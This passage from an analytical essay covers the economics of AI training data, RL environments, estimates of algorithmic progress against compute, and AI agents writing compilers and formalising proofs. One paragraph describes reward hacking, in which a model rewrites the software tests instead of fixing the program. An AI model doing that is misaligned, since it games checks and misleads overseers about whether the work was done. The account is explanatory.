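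Models have since become good enough that ordinary contractors can no longer judge many of their answers. Developers now pay specialists, who often write a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should contain. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, about ten for each. For example, if someone asks about an unconscious neighbour, an answer may earn points for telling them to call an ambulance first. Another model then grades the answers against the rubric, so doctors do not have to read every one.

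Rubrics look a lot like the rules in an expert system, and a specialist again has to put knowledge into words. But rubrics can leave out much more. A rubric doesn't have to explain what an ambulance is, because the model learned that in training. It only has to cover the points the model might get wrong.

### Training environments

A growing part of the work is building *training environments*, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reported that this method made up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, a large data company, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

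To teach a model to use a bank's website, developers might go through these steps:

1. Build a working copy of the site, with invented customers and accounts, that allows for almost anything a user might click.
2. Write tasks, such as moving 200 dollars to a savings account.
3. Write a grader that checks whether the right amount ended up in the right place.
4. Let a model attempt the tasks, read the attempts that scored well, and correct any task that it passed by cheating.

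The last step can take many rounds. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and suppliers for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), which Epoch AI published. One of the interviewees' main concerns was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. If the grader runs software tests, for example, a model may change the tests instead of fixing the program. The interviewees also found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering their quality.

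A simple environment is fairly cheap. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, put the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds. The total is several million dollars, a small sum for such a company. Harder tasks cost more to design. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicted that AI developers would soon prefer a smaller number of carefully made tasks. If a model makes 500 attempts at a task and each uses a dollar's worth of compute, a faulty task wastes $500 every time developers train on it, so they have reason to spend a similar amount on getting it right. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if customers agree, but the reasoning seems sound. It also implies that compute and data structuring are complements, since cheaper design is of little use if it wastes compute.

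### What companies spend on human data

No public figure covers the whole market, but several show its rough size. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to teach and test models, had revenue of 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026. The figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, as summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About 91 per cent came from companies that build general AI models, and Mercor passed on about two thirds to its contractors. Ignoring inflation, Mercor's customers spent about as much every two months as Cyc cost in four decades.

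Pay for the scarcest specialists is high. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights lawyers. In November 2026 Mercor raised 750 million dollars at a valuation of 20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but his customers' spending has so far been consistent with it.

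Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on training environments over the following year. If it spent a billion evenly over that year, it spent about 500 million in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least 5.93 billion dollars on compute for training, research and internal use in those six months, about twelve times as much. This comparison is rough, because Anthropic may not have spent what it discussed.

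The two kinds of spending also overlap. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute, but it mentions guesses that about 20 per cent of the compute is used to generate data. For Anthropic, a fifth of 5.93 billion dollars would be about 1.2 billion in half a year, more than twice its supposed spending on environments.

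### The unpaid labour in training text

These budgets leave out most of the human work behind a language model, the writing of its training text, because developers collected that text from the web for almost nothing. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write it from scratch. The estimate assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a thousand words cost about $2.14, and a trillion words cost about $2.14 billion.

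They compared this with the cost of training 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, counting hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. The text cost at least ten times as much as the training for every model, and usually no more than 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train.

The assumed wage is deliberately low. At these rates the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have cost 85,560 dollars to write, but its 15th edition actually cost about 32 million dollars before printing, almost 400 times as much. In a 2025 legal settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly 500,000 books, whereas Kandpal and Raffel price a novel at 150 dollars. But the settlement concerned pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training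 on the books was lawful.

In other ways the estimate is too high. A developer who had to pay for every word would buy far fewer. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which models trained on the same text four times learned almost as much as from fresh text, so repeating text could cut the bill by up to three quarters. FineWeb's makers got better results on some tests after discarding more than 90 per cent of their text. The 64 models also share much of their text, which people had to write only once. In the average-cost formula *F*/*n* + *c*, the writing is part of *F*, so its cost per model falls as more developers use it.

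Kandpal and Raffel want developers to pay the writers. They also present the opposing view that a model learns from public text much as a person does, and that an engineer who is promoted after reading a helpful blog post doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise. But the text can be essential to a model even if nobody deserves payment for it.

An input matters to production if output would fall without it, even if it is free, as rain is to a farmer. The text of the web was nearly free to developers of language models, because people had written it for their own reasons and copying it costs almost nothing. Without it, a developer would have had to pay writers or settle for a much weaker model. Anyone who looks only at spending will therefore overestimate how much hardware contributed to the progress of language models. Part of that progress came from decades of writing that happened to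 be available when machines became fast enough to use it.

The supply of text is also growing far more slowly than computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of usable human text was about 300 trillion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion that year. Training sets were doubling every eight months, and at that pace one the size of Llama 3's would grow to match the whole stock in just under three years. Developers therefore can't keep scaling up on free text for long. They can go further by repeating text, using pictures and video, or having models write new material, so this limit need not stop progress.

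### Could a shortage of data slow self-improvement?

Some forecasters expect *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, to transform the world within about a year of AI research being automated. Others think the need for data will make this take several years.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that AI research itself depends on many skills that people learn from experience, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done yet.

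Reed gave the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even if every employee wore a camera and explained each step aloud, AI developers would need months of recordings before they could start using them. The first attempt would probably fail, and people would have to work out how to learn from the recordings. None of these delays is long by itself, but they come one after another, so a larger budget cannot remove them all.

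People who build training environments report a similar shortage. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, makes tasks that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Writing these tasks requires experts at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says there are only so many good ones. He warned that rushing the work would produce "slop". Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, expects models to need enormous numbers of recordings of experts at work in every field where they are meant to be competent.

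The best reply comes from areas in which a computer can check the answer. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so a model can generate many mathematical problems and solutions, and its developers can train the next model on those that pass. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero went further. People gave it the rules of chess, which exactly determine the result of every game, and it generated all its training examples by playing against itself. It overtook the strongest existing chess program in four hours, though it used about 5,000 specialised chips to play the games.

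Models can also invent their own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model write and solve small programming puzzles, and ordinary software checked both steps by running the code. The model did better overall on coding and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But it had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, so the method replaced human data only in the last stage of training.

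Much of AI research can be checked this way, since researchers can test whether a program runs and whether a new training method lowers the error rate. This is probably why optimists expect AI research to be automated before most other work. Choosing which expensive experiment to run is harder to grade, because the results may take months. Rubrics help with some tasks that have no exact answer, but how well they work is limited by the skill of the specialist who writes them and the ability of the model that applies them.

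Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks that researchers, whether human or AI, will find much more efficient ways for AI to learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than a self-driving car needs. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the start-up Flapping Airplanes estimates that people use data 100,000 to a million times more efficiently than current models. The company has raised $180 million to try to close the gap. The founder of another start-up is aiming for models that need a hundredth of the data.

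The teenager proves that efficient learning is possible. But the 20 hours leave out about 16 years of seeing and moving, and whatever natural selection built into the brain before that. Researchers can also know that a good learning method exists without knowing how much searching they will have to do to find it.

Davidson also expects skills to transfer between fields. A system that had quickly taught itself law, video games and drug research would probably have found a general way to learn, and might need only a small sample of human work in each new field. Current training provides limited evidence for this. Chetan Rane, who runs product development for environments at Scale AI, told Kantrowitz that models carry over some of what they learn from one task to another, but with "fundamental limitations". Scale AI sells environments for separate tasks, so it would lose business if models became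 much better at transferring skills.

Davidson's last argument is that the market will find a way if money can solve the problem. Companies can pay for more lawyers and more copies of websites, but money helps much less when the missing data is the outcome of a decision that takes five years to play out. The recent rise in spending does not show who is right, because companies may be paying more for each skill or teaching their models more skills. Telling these apart requires knowing how much it costs to add a new skill and whether that cost falls as models improve.

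## How much AI progress came from more compute, and how much from better design?

AI developers rarely disclose what it costs to teach a model a new skill. But a few have recently gone public or applied to, and had to publish accounts showing what they spend on staff and compute. Compute is the largest cost, and most research compute goes to work other than training the models that are released.

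### How developers divide their spending

In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff, including the shares they received, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing four large models, among them GPT-4. Most of the rest was computing hardware, and only a few per cent was energy. The company accounts are more recent and cover all spending, including the cost of running models for users:

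| Company and period | Compute for research and internal use | Compute for serving users | Staff | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least 35% | at most 18% | about 47% together with everything else | |

Epoch AI took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, from their share prospectuses. The Anthropic row uses the compute costs that Tom's Hardware worked out from the company's filing, divided by total costs of about 17 billion dollars (its revenue plus the operating loss of 693 million dollars reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*). If we count only research compute and staff, which is closer to what Cottier's team measured, staff made up 25 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 28 per cent at Z.ai, slightly below the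 2024 range.

Anthropic's staff cost more than its accounts show so far. The company recorded 2.2 billion dollars of stock-based pay in those six months, but it had also built up another 2.9 billion that it will record only when it goes public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

Staff and compute are also getting harder to separate. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of its Claude models overtook its monthly spending on personnel in April 2026. That comparison excludes stock-based pay and values the usage at the prices customers pay, which exaggerates the cost of the usage. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, so a dollar's worth of internal use may cost it about 15 cents.

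Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than its workforce. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports a 329 per cent rise in compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026, and headcount growth of about 170 per cent over a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's compute bill at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. With about 5,300 employees, Anthropic spent roughly 1.9 million dollars on compute per employee that quarter, though customers used some of that compute.

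### Most research compute does not train the released model

The final training run produces the model a company releases. Before it, developers test ideas in smaller runs, generate training text and train models that the public never sees.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, starting from figures the company had shown investors. These listed 3 billion dollars for training, 1.8 billion for serving users and 1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it doubled the research figure and added the 3 billion for training, which gave 5 billion for research and development. It estimated that only about 500 million of that went to final training runs.

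The $500 million is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't publish the details. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs took 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The MiniMax share depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12 per cent without the Hailuo models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably lower than their share of spending.

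Much of the remaining 77 to 90 per cent is a design cost, since it pays for finding out what works. A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip some of this search and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Charts of the compute used to train famous models leave out most of the compute that developers bought to make those models. Some of the improvements that people credit to clever design also took substantial resources to find, including compute.

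### Measuring algorithmic progress

For some ordinary programs, researchers can compare design with hardware directly by running old and new programs on old and new machines. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no conditions. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as early-2000s solvers running on computers from 2019. Better design therefore improved performance about as much as better hardware did over those twenty years.

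Nobody has trained the language models of 2014 with a modern budget, so Ho's team used statistics instead. They defined *algorithmic progress* as a fall in the compute needed to reach the same performance. Performance here means *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a standard set of texts. They collected results for about 230 models and fitted a formula in which loss depends on the model's size and the amount of training text:

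loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, *D* is the number of tokens it trained on, and the other letters are constants that the team estimated from the data. Loss falls as *N* and *D* grow. To account for better methods, the team multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model of the same size. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the two growth rates together give a growth rate for compute.

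By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that AI methods became about 22,000 times as efficient, though later papers often attach the same number to the years from 2012. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. A million-fold increase is 20 doublings and a 22,000-fold increase is a little over 14, so compute would account for just under 60 per cent of the progress. A second method, which averages how much each factor contributes, put compute's share at 60 to 95 per cent.

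The team warned against taking the 22,000 literally. No pair of models in their data showed a gain that large. Designs also improved as computing power grew, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the formula cannot distinguish a better training method from better training text.

Something besides compute has improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The difference suggests that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

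### Whitfill's correction

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that methods differ and that developers can see how good theirs are before they decide how much compute to use. A company with better methods may need less training text to beat its rivals. Models trained on little text then do surprisingly well, so extra text looks less useful than it is, and the formula wrongly attributes the difference to time.

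Whitfill found a sign of this in the exponent *β*, which measures how much extra text helps. Experiments that keep the method fixed give a *β* of around 0.37, whereas Ho's team estimated about 0.04. Ho's team calculated the rate of progress by dividing by *β*, so if their *β* is nine times too small, their rate is nine times too fast. Because progress compounds, correcting the rate would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to its ninth root, about 3, rather than to a ninth of its size.

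Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate because the two values of *β* could differ for many other reasons. The error could also be in the opposite direction if the companies with the most text also have the best methods. In his simulations, a true gain of 45 per cent a year could appear as 16.5 per cent or as 93 per cent, depending on how methods and the amount of text were related.

Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection was potentially devastating. But he still thought progress was fast, because several studies with different methods had found gains of several-fold a year. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 study, his estimate includes *post-training*, the later stages that teach a model to answer questions or reason at length. The range is so wide that it is hard to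 say whether compute or design contributed more.

### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the gains by experiment. They started with a small transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. In tests called *ablations*, they swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

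| Component | Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals in the network at a similar strength | Before each step instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting connections during training | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Position encoding, which tells the network the order of the tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function, a simple operation inside each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17-fold |
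| Learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage | Three common schedules compared | less than 1.05-fold |

These gains are smaller in combination than when measured separately. When the team reversed all the changes except the optimiser, four in total, the separate results implied a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the original because nothing around it fits. Testing changes one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

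The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Earlier studies suggested gains of about 2-fold from networks that use only some of their parts for each token, 3-fold from better text and 1.6-fold from better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, or about 1/290 of 22,000.

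### Gains that grow with compute

To find the missing gain, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers at about a dozen or more sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss that small models can reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss that took more compute.

This is because the two designs improve at different rates as compute grows. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, the team found that loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 for transformers and compute^−0.067 for LSTMs. If a transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to match the improvement. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, switching from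 LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold advantage, not counting later refinements.

Most of those refinements, however, gave a roughly constant advantage. A transformer with four of its components replaced by older ones had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so it lagged by about the same amount at every size the team tested.

One more change depended on scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger network. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the network and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations differ little at the scale of OpenAI's experiments but diverge in larger runs. Gundlach's team calculated that the newer advice cut the compute needed 3.7-fold at 2023 budgets, assuming developers had been following the older advice.

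Multiplying these two gains by 2.6 for all the smaller changes gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. (The first version of the paper gave 6,930-fold.) Ho's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of the total, measured in doublings. At the small scale of 10^16 operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from ten years of Moore's law.

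The size of these numbers is much less certain than their direction. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations. The result for 2023 is for runs of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about 100,000 times as large. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total falls to 485-fold or rises to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 operations. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied these assumptions, and an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

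### Better text as part of better design

Gundlach's experiments used the same text throughout, so they could not measure the gains from better text. Patel and Han (2026) measured those gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained models on combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 operations, the newest text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute and the newest design to a 3.7-fold increase. Together they were equivalent to a 1.57-fold increase a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so overlaps between improvements matter here too.

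The 12-fold saving in compute may not apply to large models. Small models learn little, so the quality of their training text matters a great deal, while large models can train on much larger amounts of mediocre text and still benefit. Strict filtering can also leave too little text for a large training run. Patel and Han think better model designs mattered mainly because they made large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Measuring the compute saved in small models does not capture this benefit.

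Some of the gain from better text may also come from matching it more closely to the tests, as Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, trained on vast amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2, from 2023, trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge expects Llama 2 would do better on a test of obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. Qwen3 is still a real improvement for someone who wants help with mathematics.

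Gains from better training text can also depend on compute used to train another model. In *distillation*, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model named BERT with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Because BERT had to be trained first, counting only DistilBERT's compute makes this look like a thirtyfold gain from design. Studies that count compute this way give design too much credit.

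### Why the credit cannot simply be split

Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in small training runs and 20 times as efficient in runs with 1,000 times as much compute. This table shows how much compute the old design would need to match each combination, taking a small run as 1:

| | Small run | Run with 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 1 | 1,000 |
| New design | 2 | 20,000 |

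A developer who goes from the old design and a small run to the new design and a large run makes 20,000-fold progress. If the design changes first, it contributes a factor of 2 and compute contributes a factor of 10,000. If compute increases first, it contributes a factor of 1,000 and the design contributes a factor of 20. The final model is the same, but design accounts for 7 per cent of the doublings when it changes first and 30 per cent when it changes second.

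Averaging the two orders gives 19 per cent, and the second method that Ho's team used works much like this. But the average is only a convention for sharing credit, and doesn't show what would happen without one of the inputs. More compute alone would have given the developer a 1,000-fold gain, and the new design alone would have given a 2-fold gain. The remaining factor of 10 requires both.

The apparent speed of algorithmic progress also depends on which older design serves as the comparison. Gundlach's team imagined a developer who trains a larger model every year but always uses the same design, a modern transformer that activates only some of its parts for each token. Although the design never changes, it seems to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, while it stays twice as good as an ordinary transformer.

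### What this means for the dispute over hardware

These results are evidence against forecasting AI progress from hardware alone. If the 352-fold estimate is right, a result that cost $10 million in compute with an early transformer in 2023 would have cost about $3.5 billion with an LSTM. Few developers would have paid that, and they would also have needed much more training text.

But the results also count against treating computing power as secondary to design. With only 10^15 operations, the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer would have improved efficiency less than tenfold. Most of the gain appeared only as computing power grew, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson.

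Designs whose value depends on scale take a lot of compute to find, because small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas may work at large scale but never be tried there because they looked useless in a small test. Developers therefore have to run some experiments at fairly large scale, which helps explain why so much research compute goes to runs other than the final one.

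Gundlach's team concluded that if compute stops growing, measured progress in algorithms may also slow. Ho finds this plausible but doubts it is the whole explanation, since models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains that improvement more easily. Patel and Han note that an automated researcher could test many data improvements by training models on different text and comparing the results, although each comparison would still use compute.

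## Can AI systems do the engineering, and has that sped up progress?

An automated researcher would have to do much of what engineers do now: decide on a change, write the code, run it and fix whatever breaks. AI companies already sell agents that attempt this. An *agent* is an AI model set to carry out a multi-step task with tools, such as a text editor and a program that runs code. If agents work well, people have less design work to do because the agents use compute to do part of it. The evidence comes from single programming tasks, whole projects and, since November 2026, the internal data of a leading AI company.

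### Trials with working programmers

METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the results.

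These programmers already knew their projects very well, so an AI assistant added little to what they knew. They also spent time reading the code it generated, then threw away more than half of it. Someone new to a project might have gained more.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools in late 2025. In the raw data, programmers from the first trial worked about 18 per cent faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent faster, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those programmers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the average gain look too small. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some programmers ran several agents at once, so METR could not tell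 how long each task had taken.

In a progress report on the same work, METR (2026) judged that recent models speed programmers up, probably by more than it measured. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the gain unknown.

Surveys report larger gains. In one that METR published in May 2026, the typical respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value can increase less than speed because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a programmer who builds a small tool in a third of the usual time gains little if the tool was hardly worth building.

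The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way then, and the programmers in it were losing time with AI while they thought they were saving it. The survey and the trial covered different people and tasks, so both results could be right. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

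### How long a task can an agent complete?

A *time horizon* measures what an AI system can do without help. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and the measurement takes four steps:

1. Pay skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and time them.
2. Have an AI system attempt the same tasks.
3. Fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.
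4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model may need only a few minutes to do them.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months is a doubling every 4.2 months, close to METR's figure, but the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

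A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can be left to work alone for three days, as an employee might be. If a project consists of five such tasks, each dependent on the one before, an agent with an even chance at each will get all five right on the first try about 3 per cent of the time. If a computer can test each result and the agent can try again after a failure, it will finish the project in an average of ten attempts in total, assuming that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. The same agent is therefore far more useful where tests are reliable.

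Tests for ordinary software often miss things that matter. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real problems from open-source projects, and an agent passes if its changes satisfy the project's tests. METR's *Notes* describe a check from March 2026 in which maintainers of such projects reviewed changes that had passed and would have rejected about half. The agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer normally would, so the result is better evidence of how much the tests miss than of what agents can achieve with feedback.

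### Two enormous proofs

Mathematics has a much better test, because a mathematician can write a proof as code in the programming language Lean, and a small program checks every step. Turning an ordinary proof into this form is called formalisation. It is slow for people because published proofs skip steps that any expert can fill in, and in Lean those steps must be written out.

In August 2026 Anthropic used its Claude models to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, had proved it in the 1990s. Dozens of agents working under one researcher produced the computer-checked version in 11 days. According to DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, the proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and is 13 million lines long, more than five times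 as long as Lean's main library of mathematics.

The agents failed at first. Anthropic found that they made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Excluding routine code, only about 7 per cent of the final proof comes from those attempts. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and others had designed.

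Prove2Me keeps a shared map of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent picks an unproved statement, takes the statements it depends on as given, and writes the proof. The agent does not need to read other agents' proofs, and it can use the map to recover its place if it loses track of its task. According to Anthropic's log of the run, the platform already held about 2,100 proved theorems on the second day.

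The agents struggled to coordinate, a problem Brooks also described in large teams of programmers. People solved it by designing a way to divide the work. Even in this project, extra compute was of limited use until somebody improved the design.

The company Axiom Math took on an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. All finite groups are built from simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes, and the classification lists every finite simple group. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, a length that Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* called unprecedented in mathematics. In a 2024 Lean community discussion, one participant thought it would be "hopeless" to get people to formalise anything so long, and proposed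 it as a standard challenge for AI.

In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days, a rate of 625 pages a day. The company's staff directed the work, which also exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Both projects had great advantages over ordinary engineering. Mathematicians had already found the proofs, over years in one case and decades in the other, so the agents worked from a detailed plan, and the goal never changed. The agents could try a step as often as they liked, because Lean would reject any errors. Nobody has to maintain a proof once it passes, whereas adapting thirteen million lines of code to new laws and new customers would be a serious burden for a company.

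Lean cannot check that a theorem means what its readers think it means. If an agent wrote a definition slightly wrong, it might prove something true but useless. This is easy to rule out for Fermat's theorem, since the statement fits on one line. For the classification, somebody has to check the definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. The same Lean user expected the exceptions to be easy to define, because they all have short descriptions. A person can therefore judge the result by reading a short specification, while Lean checks the 15,000 pages' worth of argument. Very few programs have such a short and exact specification.

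### Large programs written by agents

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 AI agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor, in about two weeks. The compiler had 100,000 lines and could translate Linux, which is a hard test. The model use cost about $20,000. Boehm's formula from the 1980s estimates 904 person-months for an ambitious program of that size, so the agents cost about $22 per estimated person-month.

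It also had serious defects. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those from GCC, a standard free compiler, even when GCC's optimisations were switched off. It relied on GCC for one piece of code that a PC needs to start Linux, because it could not produce that code itself. Towards the end of development, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, as Brooks and Lanier described in large programs written by people.

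Carlini wrote none of the compiler himself and put most of his effort into the agents' environment, especially the tests. C already has a published standard and thousands of test programs collected by compiler writers, and when the new compiler failed, he could use GCC to find which file caused the failure. A team building something new would have to create all of that.

Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, had tried a larger program a month earlier. Its agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week, but line count is a poor measure of progress for agents, as it is for people. Programmers who downloaded the code found that it would not compile, and Cursor had to repair it. The browser also relied on existing open-source components for reading web pages, although the company had described it as built from scratch.

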